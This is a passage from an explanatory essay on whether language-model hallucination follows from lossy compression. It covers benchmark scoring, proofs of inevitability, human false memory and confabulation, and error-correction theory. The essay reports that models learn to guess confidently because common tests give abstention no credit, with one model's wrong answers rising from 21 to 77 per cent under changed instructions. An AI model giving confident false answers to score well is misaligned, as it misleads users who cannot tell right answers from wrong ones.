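| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −8.97 |

(The 2025 paper gives a cost of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but the formula gives 3, which the 2026 version uses.)

In a review of ten influential benchmarks, nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but it may score that answer lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

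The 2026 version adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. These are the percentages for two OpenAI models:

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring rule stated | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule stated | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

In the first two rows, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. The last two rows matter more for the argument from compression. They come from the same model with the same stored information, and a change in the instructions raised its share of wrong answers from 21 to 77 per cent. The information lost in training determined which questions the model could not answer, but the instructions determined whether it gave a false answer to those questions or none.

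Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, which fell from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero, where the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining. Without the remedy, the models still answered too readily. At a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to say "I don't know" every time.

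These experiments show that common scoring rules would discourage a developer from adopting a remedy that works, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from those rules. A model might also guess because people rarely write "I don't know" in the text it learned from.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2026 for calling invented answers guesses rather than hallucinations. The word "guess" fits the exam theory and doesn't suggest a malfunction, but it covers both confabulations and guesses that come with a warning.

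Commercial pressure may encourage guessing just as the tests do. If so, changing the tests to reward abstention would not be enough. A chatbot that declined 63 per cent of questions, as GPT-5-mini did, might lose users to one that always answered. Those users would gain little by switching, since GPT-5-mini gave only about 6 more right answers per hundred questions when it answered nearly everything, along with 56 more wrong ones. But users who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones would notice only that one chatbot answers more often.

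### Learning from true examples alone

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) proves that learning to avoid false statements can be impossible without examples marked as false, even if every training example is true and the learner has only two candidate models.

Suppose two candidate models both write the statements in the training text, but one also writes a set of new statements, A, and the other a different set, B. In one possible world everything in A is true and everything in B is false, and in another the reverse holds. The training text is identical in both worlds, so any rule for choosing between the models based on that text picks the wrong one in at least one world. Storing the text perfectly doesn't help, because the text doesn't show which set is true.

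The learner needs some prior assumption about what the truth looks like. Wu and colleagues showed that learning becomes possible if the true statements follow a pattern from a sufficiently limited family, as they do in arithmetic but not for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues note that a model can also avoid errors by only repeating sentences from an error-free text, but such a model has not learned the language. According to them, related theorems by other researchers show that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its examples must either produce some invalid sentences or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

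### Truths designed to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a more sweeping claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a language model as any program that always produces an output, however much time or memory it needs. They assume that each question has exactly one right answer, and count a model as hallucinating if it gets any question wrong. They then use diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

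List all the models in some class, list all possible questions, and write down every model's answer to every question. Then make up the truth by going down the diagonal and changing each answer, here by adding 1:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Model B | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Model C | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Truth | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Models and questions can each be numbered in an endless list. If the correct answer to each question differs from the answer of the model with the same number, the first model is wrong on question 1, the second on question 2, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong. More training doesn't prevent this, because each stage of a model's training has its own place in the list. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models up to that number, every model is wrong on infinitely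 many questions.

Xu and colleagues' proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models' answers. Real facts, such as people's birthdays, aren't chosen that way. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one. But they prove only that every model gets some function wrong, and that function may be one that nobody will ever ask about. They also give natural examples, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so a model with limited time must fail once n is large, though it could truthfully reply that the list is too long.

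They concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that the theorem does not apply to models that can consult outside sources of knowledge. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) draws a broader conclusion from the same kind of proof, calling hallucination pervasive rather than exceptional because each model fails on infinitely many inputs.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) replies that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all later ones incorrectly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but a user meets an error only about once in a million questions.

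They prove that, in principle, enough correct training examples can bring the probability of error as close to zero as one likes, whatever the truth is and however often each question comes up. Their proof uses a program that memorises its examples. The program ignores very long questions, which are rare. There are only finitely many shorter questions, so with enough data the examples will include nearly all of those that people ask.

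The method requires an absurd amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, and the program may need examples of most of them. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and do not recommend the method. They want to show only that real models go wrong because of their data or algorithm, not because of the diagonal argument.

Their result also makes it harder to dismiss memory as a cause. The diagonal argument does not depend on a shortage of memory, but this reply to it depends on having plenty, because the memoriser has to store every short question and its answer. However, the memoriser outputs a blank for any other question, so it never confabulates in the sense of giving a specific false detail, although Suzuki and colleagues count the blank as a hallucination unless it happens to be an acceptable answer.

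### A world that keeps changing

The memoriser works only if future questions resemble past ones and the right answers stay the same. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that neither holds outside the laboratory. He treats hallucination as a failure of generalisation. In a closed world, where the conditions of use match those of training, better methods can reduce such failures. In an open world, new situations can always arise, so any rule drawn from past experience may fail, and he concludes that some hallucination is unavoidable. (Guo and Li's theorem about recognising facts assumes the opposite, a fixed list of possible claims.)

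More memory does not solve this, because no record of the past contains the future. The argument also limits the database counterexample. The symbol for gold will not change, but an entry for the current prime minister will eventually be false, and the database will still return it as if it were true. Adding a date to each entry fixes that case, because a statement about who was prime minister in March 2025 stays true. Getting a system to abstain on unfamiliar questions is harder, because its method for recognising them also comes from past experience.

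Still, the open world guarantees only that any system that makes predictions about new situations will sometimes be wrong. This is weaker than step 5's claim about confident invention. Weather forecasters, for example, also face an open world, but they express their uncertainty as percentages.

### A "pumping lemma" for finite capacity

In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, a paper for the AAAI-26 conference, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable at three levels. One uses the diagonal argument, and another uses Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The third, which they think may be the most common in practice, returns to limited memory with a "pumping lemma" about finite capacity.

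The proof defines a model's capacity as its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces the model. It starts with a set of right answers that nearly fills this capacity, then replaces the right answer to one question with a long random string, z. The model has no room for z, so it gives z almost no probability. The proof measures hallucination as −log of the probability of the right answer, so the score exceeds any chosen limit.

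The proof is much narrower than the claim because it concerns only one question, which the prover chooses after the model is complete. The model may answer every other question correctly. The proof also works for a model with unlimited memory, because any model has to divide a total probability of 1 among the possible answers. There are a million six-digit strings, so at least one gets a probability of one in a million or less. If the prover picks that string as the correct answer, the model scores badly, and longer strings can make its score arbitrarily bad.

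The measure also gives the worst possible score, infinity, to a model that always replies "I don't know", because that model gives z a probability of zero. The same problem affects the level based on Turing's proof, where Shi and colleagues write that a model must "guess or refuse" and count both as hallucination. Their proposed way to avoid hallucination, letting the model consult an outside source, works because they define the truth as whatever that source returns, whereas a real search engine can return false information.

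The core of the lemma is sound. If the shortest description of a random text is much longer than the model, the model cannot reliably reproduce that text. This is the counting argument for step 2 in another form. Shi and colleagues give the example of a request to recite a paragraph from page 78 of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* word for word. They write that a model without room for the paragraph might paraphrase, simplify or fabricate. The proof does not determine which of these the model will do.

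## Evidence from human memory and perception

People also struggle to recite a page they have read. In *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described asking people to read a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and rewrite it from memory after longer and longer delays. His English readers found the tale strange, and their versions became shorter and more like stories they already knew. For example, some changed its canoes to boats. Bartlett concluded that people remember an outline and reconstruct the rest from what they expect.

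Other psychologists failed to repeat Bartlett's result until Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely. They tested people's memory of the same story after 15 minutes, a week and, for those they could still reach, six months. People forgot more of the story over time, and distortions made up a growing share of what they still recalled. After long delays, they also added statements that were not in the story.

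Bartlett's work supports step 4 less strongly than its reputation suggests. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out that he also recorded impressively detailed and accurate recall, and argues that his experiments do not show that memory is inherently unreliable. His participants left out far more than they made up, and a retelling that omits details can still be accurate.

### Memory as compression

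Some researchers now describe this kind of remembering in terms of data compression. In *Categorization is ‘baked’ into the brain* (2026), Barrett and Miller find a basis for it in the anatomy of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Signals from the eyes, ears and skin arrive at areas with many small, sparsely connected neurons and pass to areas with fewer, larger and more densely connected ones. On the way, the signals lose fine detail and become more abstract summaries. Barrett and Miller call this lossy compression and add that the brain must infer the missing details when it remembers them later. The anatomy supports the claim that detail is lost, but it does not show that a person has to fill it in.

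In *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory* (2020), Bates and Jacobs start from the same premise as steps 1 and 2: the senses deliver more information than people have the capacity for, so "faulty perception and memory" are inevitable. The paper then uses rate-distortion theory, which gives the lowest average error possible for a given number of bits, to predict what the faults will look like.

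Their main prediction is that errors lean towards the typical. Suppose a gardener has seen many leaves whose widths follow a bell curve, with a mean of 50 millimetres and a standard deviation of 10. If the gardener has R bits for each leaf and wants the lowest squared error, a leaf of width x should come back, on average, as

50 + (1 − 2^(−2R)) × (x − 50)

The table shows what this standard formula gives for a wide leaf and a narrow one.

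| Bits per leaf | Average recollection of a 70 mm leaf | Average recollection of a 40 mm leaf | Typical error over all leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.8 mm | 40.6 mm | 2.5 mm |
| 1 | 65.0 mm | 42.5 mm | 5.0 mm |
| 0.5 | 60.0 mm | 45.0 mm | 7.1 mm |
| 0 | 50.0 mm | 50.0 mm | 10.0 mm |

The pull towards 50 makes the recollections more accurate overall. With one bit per leaf, the gardener could correct for the pull so that each width came out right on average, but the typical error would rise from 5 to about 5.8 millimetres. Bias in recall can therefore result from using the retained information well.

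With no bits left, the best answer is always 50 millimetres. The decoder that always answered 0 when the truth was +1 or −1 used the same strategy, but here the average is also the most ordinary value, so nobody can tell from the answer that the memory is gone. If leaves come in two kinds, narrow and wide, a memory with few bits will instead return a typical width for the nearer kind. In both cases, the theory assumes that the gardener has to name a width.

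Bates and Jacobs review experiments consistent with this theory. In one, people remembered the leaf widths of artificial plants better when the widths clustered around a typical value than when they were spread evenly. The theory predicts this because clustered values take fewer bits to encode. In another, people learned to sort plants by one feature, such as leaf width, and to ignore another, such as leaf angle. Their memory then improved for the useful feature and got worse for the other.

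People also adjust their errors to the penalties for making them. In a 1978 experiment that Bates and Jacobs describe, people judged the loudness of tones and lost more points for guessing too high than too low. They made fewer overestimates and more underestimates than people who faced equal penalties. Limited capacity therefore does not determine which mistakes a person makes, or how often a language model guesses.

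Losing detail can help people avoid a false memory. Zhou, Noh and colleagues (2025), in *A compressed code for memory discrimination*, analysed tests in which people saw pictures of everyday objects and later had to tell them apart from similar new ones. They used neural networks to estimate how much information compression could discard from each pair of pictures. People tended to do better on pairs that allowed more loss, apparently because the loss removed what the two pictures had in common. However, people did worse on pictures that lost a lot of information for each small increase in compression error, and more often mistook a new picture for an old one.

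### Recalling a word that nobody said

*Creating False Memories* (1995), by Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, reports the best-known false-memory experiment, which revived a method James Deese had used in 1959. People heard lists of words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", that were all associated with a word missing from the list, in this case "sleep". Straight afterwards, they wrote down the words they remembered, and they included the missing word, known as the lure, 40 per cent of the time. In a second experiment with longer lists, the rate was 55 per cent. When people later had to pick out the words they had heard, they chose the lures about as often as the real ones.

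The effect depends heavily on the list. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists designed to produce it. At least 60 per cent of people recalled the lure after the most effective lists, but other lists worked much less well.

These errors count as confabulations in the broad sense, because people report a specific word they never heard and often feel sure of it. Any account of the errors must also explain why they go in a predictable direction.

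### A model that forgets the words before the topic

Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, explain the direction of memory errors by what they call semantic compression. They propose that the brain uses its general knowledge of the world to compress an experience, storing what kind of thing happened and filling in the rest from that knowledge. They note that people's errors look nothing like the blocky artifacts of an over-compressed JPEG.

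They built this into a type of neural network called a variational autoencoder. An encoder turns each list of words into 100 numbers, and a decoder turns the numbers back into probabilities for words. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

L = D + βR

D is the distortion, R is the number of bits the stored numbers carry about the list, and β is the penalty per bit. The network can store a lot about each list when β is low, but only what reduces the error most when β is high.

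The network learned from 40-word excerpts of Wikipedia, without regard to word order. Words on the same topic tend to occur together, so an efficient code records the topics first. The researchers then gave the network Roediger and McDermott's lists and had it produce words from the stored numbers. It recalled these lists better than lists of random words, but, like people, it also produced the lures about as often as the words on the lists.

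The model's more distinctive prediction is that as compression increases, recall of the real words falls steadily, while recall of the lure first rises and then falls. With plenty of bits, the network stores which words were on the list, which is enough to exclude "sleep". With fewer bits, it stores little more than the topic, and the lure is one of the most typical words for that topic. With hardly any bits, it loses the topic too and produces words that often occur together but are unrelated to the list.

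To compare the model with people, Nagy and colleagues assumed that the brain stores a memory in fewer bits as the memory ages. In one experiment they cite, recall of the real words dropped sharply over three weeks while recall of the lures hardly changed. In another, recall of the lures had also fallen almost to zero after two months. So the gap between recall of the real words and recall of the lures widened and then closed, as in the model.

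The match is suggestive but loose. The theory does not determine how many bits a memory should have after three weeks, so the researchers had to choose a starting value of β to fit the data. They also trained a separate network for each level of compression, so no single network forgot anything. When they trained the model on an artificial vocabulary instead of Wikipedia, false recall fell from the starting point they had chosen for immediate recall instead of rising, though it fell less than correct recall did.

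The model also has no way to signal that the topic is gone, so the decoder produces words anyway. People who have forgotten the topic can write down fewer words or none, and low recall of both real words and lures after two months is consistent with this. The model therefore explains which false word someone produces, but not why they produce one instead of stopping.

The same approach accounts for errors with other material. People who saw an ambiguous sketch labelled as either glasses or a dumbbell later drew it from memory to look more like the labelled object, and this bias grew with delay. Networks trained on glasses and dumbbells showed the same bias, which grew with compression. In stories, the additions can be more elaborate. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* describes a computer model that retells stories from a stored gist. In one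 story, Jane oversleeps on the first day of her new job and arrives an hour late. In the model's retelling, she also has trouble finding the office building and gets lost.

But general knowledge also makes memory more accurate. After seeing a position from a real chess game for less than ten seconds, amateurs can reconstruct about five pieces and grandmasters nearly the whole board. If the pieces are placed randomly, the experts lose most of their advantage. Nagy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained networks on between 0.1 and 90 per cent of about 250,000 chess positions. The networks left out more pieces, and replaced more with different ones, on random boards. As with lost detail in pictures, the expectations that lead a decoder to invent things also help it fill gaps correctly.

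People could also remember the missing word for a reason other than compression. Hearing "bed" and "rest" may make a person think of "sleep", and the person may later confuse having thought of the word with having heard it. On that account, the memory of the word is real, and the only information that has to be lost is where the word came from.

*Bartlett revisited* shows that the share of false recall can grow without people inventing more. People passed along word lists, each recalling the previous person's version, and many of the original words dropped out along the way. The number of falsely recalled lures stayed about the same, so they made up a larger share of what was left.

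### People with exceptional memories

If false memories come from lost detail, people who retain more detail might have fewer of them. A few people have highly superior autobiographical memory. They can name the day of the week for almost any date since their childhood and describe what they did that day. About 97 per cent of the details that researchers can check are correct.

Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013), in *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, compared 20 such people with 38 others of similar age and sex. On a recognition test with 20 word lists, those with superior memory correctly recognised more of the real words, but they accepted just as many lures:

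| Percentage accepted as seen before | Superior memory | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the lists | 76.6 | 64.8 |
| Lures | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| Unrelated new words | 19.7 | 25.2 |

(The difference for unrelated words was not statistically significant.)

In a second test, people watched two slideshows of staged crimes and later read descriptions that contained six false details. In a memory test afterward, those with superior memory chose more of these details, an average of 2.65, compared with 1.92 for the other group. When the researchers counted only the details that people also said they had seen in the photographs, the two groups' averages were about equal.

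The researchers also told people, falsely, that there was footage of United Airlines Flight 93 crashing in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001. On a questionnaire, 20 per cent of the superior-memory group and 29 per cent of the others reported having seen it. In a later interview, after the researchers carefully explained which footage they meant, 10 and 18 per cent still said they had seen it. With groups this small, neither difference is statistically significant.

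Patihis and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is probably basic to human memory and that nobody may be immune to its errors. Their results are ambiguous evidence for the argument from compression. People who can remember an extraordinary amount about their lives still form false memories, which suggests that more storage would not fully prevent them. But people with this ability get average scores on most laboratory memory tests, so they may not be able to store more of a word list than anyone else. *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, a systematic review, found strong evidence that the ability involves extraordinary retrieval, which is different from extra storage.

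### Trusting what the eye cannot see

Vision is a clearer case of confident invention. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve exits, because that area has no cells to detect light. People rarely notice the gap because the brain fills it in to match the surroundings.

*Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones* (Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues, 2017) reports five experiments, with 100 people, on how much people trust this filled-in detail. Special glasses showed each image to only one eye, so the researchers could place one striped patch over an eye's blind spot and another at the same distance on the opposite side, where the viewing eye could see all of it. Some patches had a small central inset with stripes running the other way. If the inset fell in the blind spot, the brain filled it in and the whole patch looked continuous.

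People had to choose the patch without an inset. In the first experiment, they were right 98.8 per cent of the time when an inset was visible. In the important trials, both patches looked continuous. The sensible choice was the patch that the eye could see completely, since the other might hide an inset, but people tended to choose the other one. Over the four experiments with this task, placing a patch in the blind spot made them about 14 percentage points more likely to choose it. They showed a similar preference in nearby parts of the visual field, but it was about 9 points weaker.

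In the remaining experiment, people had to choose the patch *with* an inset. They now preferred the fully visible patch, which was again the worse choice. So they treated the blind-spot patch as the better example of continuous stripes, rather than just liking it more.

This is good evidence that a healthy brain can produce detail without any input and trust it more than detail the eye received. It isn't evidence about lossy compression, because the eye never received the missing detail and so the brain had nothing to discard. The preference also shows that the brain had the information it needed for a warning, since people could not have preferred the blind-spot patch unless something in their brains distinguished it from the other one. But they trusted the blind-spot patch more when that information should have made them trust it less.

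People are not always confident in what they fill in. *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision* reports similar overconfidence at the centre of vision in dim light, where the eye also has a gap. But *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* reports that when one object hides part of another, people complete the hidden part with low confidence. A person who sees a dog behind a fence assumes that the rest of the dog is there, but knows that the fence is in the way. The brain fills in missing detail in each case, but whether it also marks that detail as a guess seems to depend on the kind of gap, which is a problem for step 4 as a general rule.

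### Confabulation after brain damage

The errors described so far occur in healthy people, whereas clinical confabulation is rarer and more severe. In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Schnider (2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was a patient at his hospital after a blood vessel burst in her brain. She was convinced that she worked there and repeatedly left her therapy sessions to see her own patients.

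Most clinical confabulations are more ordinary than that. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) put bizarre or fantastic ones at less than 5 per cent. They describe a man waiting for a brain scan who told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that he had problems too and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Only someone who knew the facts could have spotted the error, as with the wrong room labels on Kriesel's plan.

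Losing memories is not enough to cause such stories, since the patients with the worst memories do not confabulate the most. The hippocampus is essential for forming new memories of events, and people who lose it on both sides of the brain have severe amnesia. Dalla Barba and La Corte write that patients with complete damage to it do not confabulate. They cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had damage to the hippocampus, and add 28 cases in which it was normal.

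Schnider disputes part of this. He reports that some confabulating patients have extensive damage to the hippocampus, so in his view severe amnesia does not protect against confabulation. But he also compares these patients with amnesic patients who do not confabulate, so both sides agree that a person can lose a great deal of memory without inventing anything to replace it.

Evidence from dementia supports the same conclusion. Alzheimer's disease is best known for memory loss, but *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* reports that confabulation is less common in it than in frontotemporal dementia, which mainly damages the front and sides of the brain.

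### A failed reality check

Schnider thinks that confabulating patients lack a check on whether a memory is relevant to the present. The psychiatrist's memory of seeing patients was real, but nothing marked it as belonging to the past. In patients who act on their confabulations, he traces the fault to the rear, inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, or to areas directly connected with it.

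He and his colleagues developed a test for this. People watch a long series of pictures and say when one has already appeared. In the first run, they can rely on familiarity, because only repeated pictures look familiar. In the second run, the same pictures appear again and people must report only repetitions within that run. Every picture now looks familiar, so they have to sense whether they have already seen it in this run or only in the first.

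Healthy people do this with little effort. Amnesic patients who don't confabulate also do about as well on later runs as on the first. On later runs, patients who confabulate more often claim falsely that they have already seen a picture in the current run. The more false claims they make, the more confused they are about the date, where they are and why. When individual patients recovered the ability to do the task, they also stopped confabulating.

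Recordings of healthy people's brain activity suggest that the check happens 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, before the person consciously recognises it. That might explain why the patients feel so certain. Schnider suggests that the check uses the same signal that occurs in an animal's brain when an expected reward fails to arrive. Patients who confabulated were slower than other amnesic patients to give up a prediction that had stopped coming true.

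Another explanation for the same patients is that remembering is an active search, and damage to the front of the brain impairs both the search and the checking of its results. A patient might then retrieve a poor match for a question and fail to reject it. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reviews work that led researchers to this idea by linking confabulation to damage in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

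Dalla Barba and La Corte propose instead that confabulation distorts the sense of personal time, which depends on the hippocampus. On their account, a patient without a hippocampus has no sense of a personal past or future to distort. If the hippocampus survives but damage elsewhere disrupts its work, the patient may mistake a habit for a particular event, as when someone in hospital says they went to work yesterday. Dalla Barba and La Corte object to any account based on one site of damage, because researchers have reported confabulation after damage to more than 20 brain regions. Schnider's claim is narrower, however, because it covers only patients who act on what they say.

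One of the oldest explanations of confabulation, and the closest to the argument from compression, is that patients make things up to fill gaps in their memory, perhaps to avoid embarrassment. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* lists this among rival theories. But it does not explain why other amnesic patients, who also have gaps in their memory, do not fill them.

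Memory loss may still contribute to clinical confabulation. The patients Schnider describes are amnesic as well as confused about reality, and another theory on the same list attributes confabulation to amnesia combined with poor mental control. But memory loss isn't sufficient. The move in step 4 from a missing detail to a confident invention also requires a fault in whatever normally checks a memory before a person acts on it or says it aloud.

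False recall in healthy people fits step 4 better, because it occurs without brain damage and the errors go in the direction that compression predicts. It also shows that a working check can miss a well-chosen lure. But the word lists are designed to fool people, so the false recall rates of 40 and 55 per cent in Roediger and McDermott's experiments are weak evidence of how often people invent things in daily life.

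### Knowing that one has forgotten

People can also tell, to some extent, what they have forgotten. In *Memory and the Feeling-of-Knowing Experience* (1965), the psychologist Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't recall an answer, he asked whether they felt they would recognise it, then gave them a multiple-choice test. They did better on the questions where they had felt they would recognise the answer. The feeling was far from perfect, since they missed some answers they had expected to recognise and picked out others they had not expected to.

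This matters for the argument from compression because the person cannot recall the answer at the time, yet doesn't make one up. They have some information about the state of their own memory and use it to abstain. The multiple-choice test also shows that some "forgotten" answers are still stored but can't be recalled, like some facts in language models.

The feeling of knowing seems to come from clues rather than from inspecting the missing answer. In *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993), Asher Koriat had people memorise short strings of letters. The more letters came to mind later, the more strongly people felt they would recognise the whole string, even if the letters were wrong. The feeling was still useful, because most of the letters that came to mind were right.

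A familiar question can also make people feel that they know the answer. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter (1992) had people practise arithmetic problems until they knew some of the answers by heart. Before each problem, they had to decide very quickly whether they could remember the answer or would have to work it out. When a new problem combined familiar numbers with a different operation, they often thought they could remember an answer they had never learned. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake when it recognised Andrej Karpathy's name and credited him with a paper he did not write.

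## How far errors can be reduced

Someone who admits to having forgotten an answer avoids making a false statement. According to step 5 of the argument from compression, engineers can make false statements rarer but never eliminate them. "Never" can mean several different things here, and it is easy to mistake a proof of one claim for a proof of another.

### Four meanings of "never eliminated"

- Some error remains on some question. Wolpert's yes-or-no device, for example, cannot correctly answer whether its own answer will be "no", even if it is right about everything else.
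- The average error rate has a positive floor. Anyone who has to predict each toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten can do no better than always to say "heads", and will be wrong 10 per cent of the time.
- The error rate can approach zero but not reach it. When a radio operator repeats a word over a crackling line, each repetition makes a mistake less likely, but no number of repetitions makes it impossible.
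- The error rate can reach zero on a bounded task. Chess programs can look up the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, leaving aside those where castling is still possible. There are more than 400 trillion such positions.

The chess tables fit into less than 20 terabytes, under half a bit per position, and they are never wrong. They are a counterexample to step 5 if it is read as a claim about every finite system and every task.

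Weaker versions of step 5 still hold, but how much they matter to someone using a chatbot depends on how often the errors occur. Unavoidable errors are harmless if they affect only one contrived question, but serious if they affect one answer in ten. The diagonal argument shows only that some questions will be answered wrongly, and Suzuki and colleagues showed that those questions can be too rare to notice.

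### Reliable results from unreliable parts

A computer can misread even a perfect table, because hardware sometimes fails. But two mid-twentieth-century results show that a machine with faulty parts need not have a minimum error rate above zero.

Suppose a line flips one bit in ten at random. The simplest defence is to send each bit several times and have the receiver accept the majority value.

| Copies of each bit | Bits still wrong after the vote |
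|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% |
| 11 | 0.03% |

The error rate approaches zero, but the message takes longer and longer to send. Shannon's noisy-channel theorem, from his 1948 paper, says that this slowdown is unnecessary. Every noisy line has a capacity, and at any speed below it some code makes the probability of error as small as the sender likes. For a line that flips each bit with probability p, the capacity per transmitted bit is

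C = 1 − h(p)

where h is the same coin entropy as in the formula for the door codes. With p = 0.1, C is about 0.53. A message of a million bits therefore needs only about 1.9 million transmitted bits, as long as the code works on long enough blocks. Eleven copies of each bit would take 11 million and still leave about 300 errors.

The proof is a counting argument. In a long block of n bits, the noise flips close to a tenth of them, so each block has about 2^(n × h(p)) likely received versions. There are 2^n possible blocks, which leaves room for about 2^(n × C) messages whose likely versions hardly overlap. Shannon showed that picking the blocks at random is nearly always good enough, and that longer blocks make a mix-up less likely.

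Above capacity, no code can reduce the error rate below a certain minimum. On this line, if every transmitted bit carries a full bit of new message, the lowest achievable error rate is one bit in ten.

A memory in effect carries a message to a later time, so the theorem applies to it too. The 1,000 door codes had an error floor because they needed 3,320 bits and the system had 640. With 4,000 bits, the system would still have been finite, but it could have stored every code. The theorem doesn't make it possible to recover details that the encoder discarded, though, because an error-correcting code protects only the information put into it.

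Shannon assumed that the sender's and receiver's equipment worked perfectly. John von Neumann dropped that assumption in his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. Making three copies of a circuit and taking a majority vote is not enough, because the part that counts the votes can fail too.

Von Neumann's solution was never to let one part decide. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same bit, and read the bundle by its majority. After each step of the calculation, the bundle passes through a layer of voting parts, each of which takes three wires at random and outputs the majority. If a share x of the wires is wrong, and each voting part gives the wrong output with probability ε, the share that is wrong afterwards is

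ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

If each voting part has a 1 per cent chance of failing (ε = 0.01) and 10 per cent of the wires in a bundle are wrong, one layer of voting reduces the share of wrong wires to 3.7 per cent. The next layer reduces it to 1.4 per cent, and further layers hold it at about 1 per cent. The bundle gives a wrong reading only if half its wires fail together, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as the bundle gets wider. The method works if the voting parts fail less than one time in six, but above that rate they add errors faster than they remove them.

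Both results depend on the faults being largely independent, which limits how far they apply to language models. Asking a model the same question twice, as Kalai and colleagues did, exposes a random guess at a stranger's birthday. But if the model has learned a common misconception from its training text, a hundred samples may all repeat it, in which case a vote among them won't correct the error.

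### Why prediction error has a floor

The best-known floor in research on language models comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. As N and D grow without limit, the last two terms vanish and leave 1.69, which researchers call the irreducible loss. This is about 2.4 bits per token, the same uncertainty as a choice among five or six equally likely tokens. The figure is an extrapolation that depends on the text and the formula. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024, they got 1.82.

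This supports a positive floor on error, but the error here is failure to predict the next token. Suppose half of all texts that begin "Einstein was born in" continue with "Ulm" and the other half with "1879". A model that gives each a probability of one half has a loss of one bit at this point, however well trained it is. But both continuations are true, so its output is never false.

A factual error may hardly affect the loss. Suppose a model gives the correct year in a 1,000-token article a probability of 0.1, and a better model gives it 0.9. The lower probability adds about 3.2 bits to the loss over the whole article, or 0.003 bits per token, which is roughly a thousandth of the irreducible loss. Yet the first model will usually get the year wrong if someone asks for it.

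Some of the irreducible loss probably comes from facts that nobody could predict, such as a stranger's birthday in an obituary. A model can still avoid stating a false date when somebody asks for the birthday, even though it can't avoid loss on that date when it reads the obituary.

### A long tail of facts

For factual questions, the shape of the remaining error depends on how often people ask about obscure things. The following example is an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose there are exactly a billion facts, and people ask about each in proportion to 1/rank, so that the second most popular fact comes up half as often as the first and the thousandth comes up a thousandth as often. A system that stores the top n covers a share of the questions equal to

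(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000,000)

which is close to (ln n + 0.58)/21.3. The last column of the table gives the room needed if each answer is as long as a random ten-digit phone number.

| Facts stored | Questions not covered | Room for the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32% | 4 megabytes |
| 10 million | 22% | 42 megabytes |
| 100 million | 11% | 415 megabytes |
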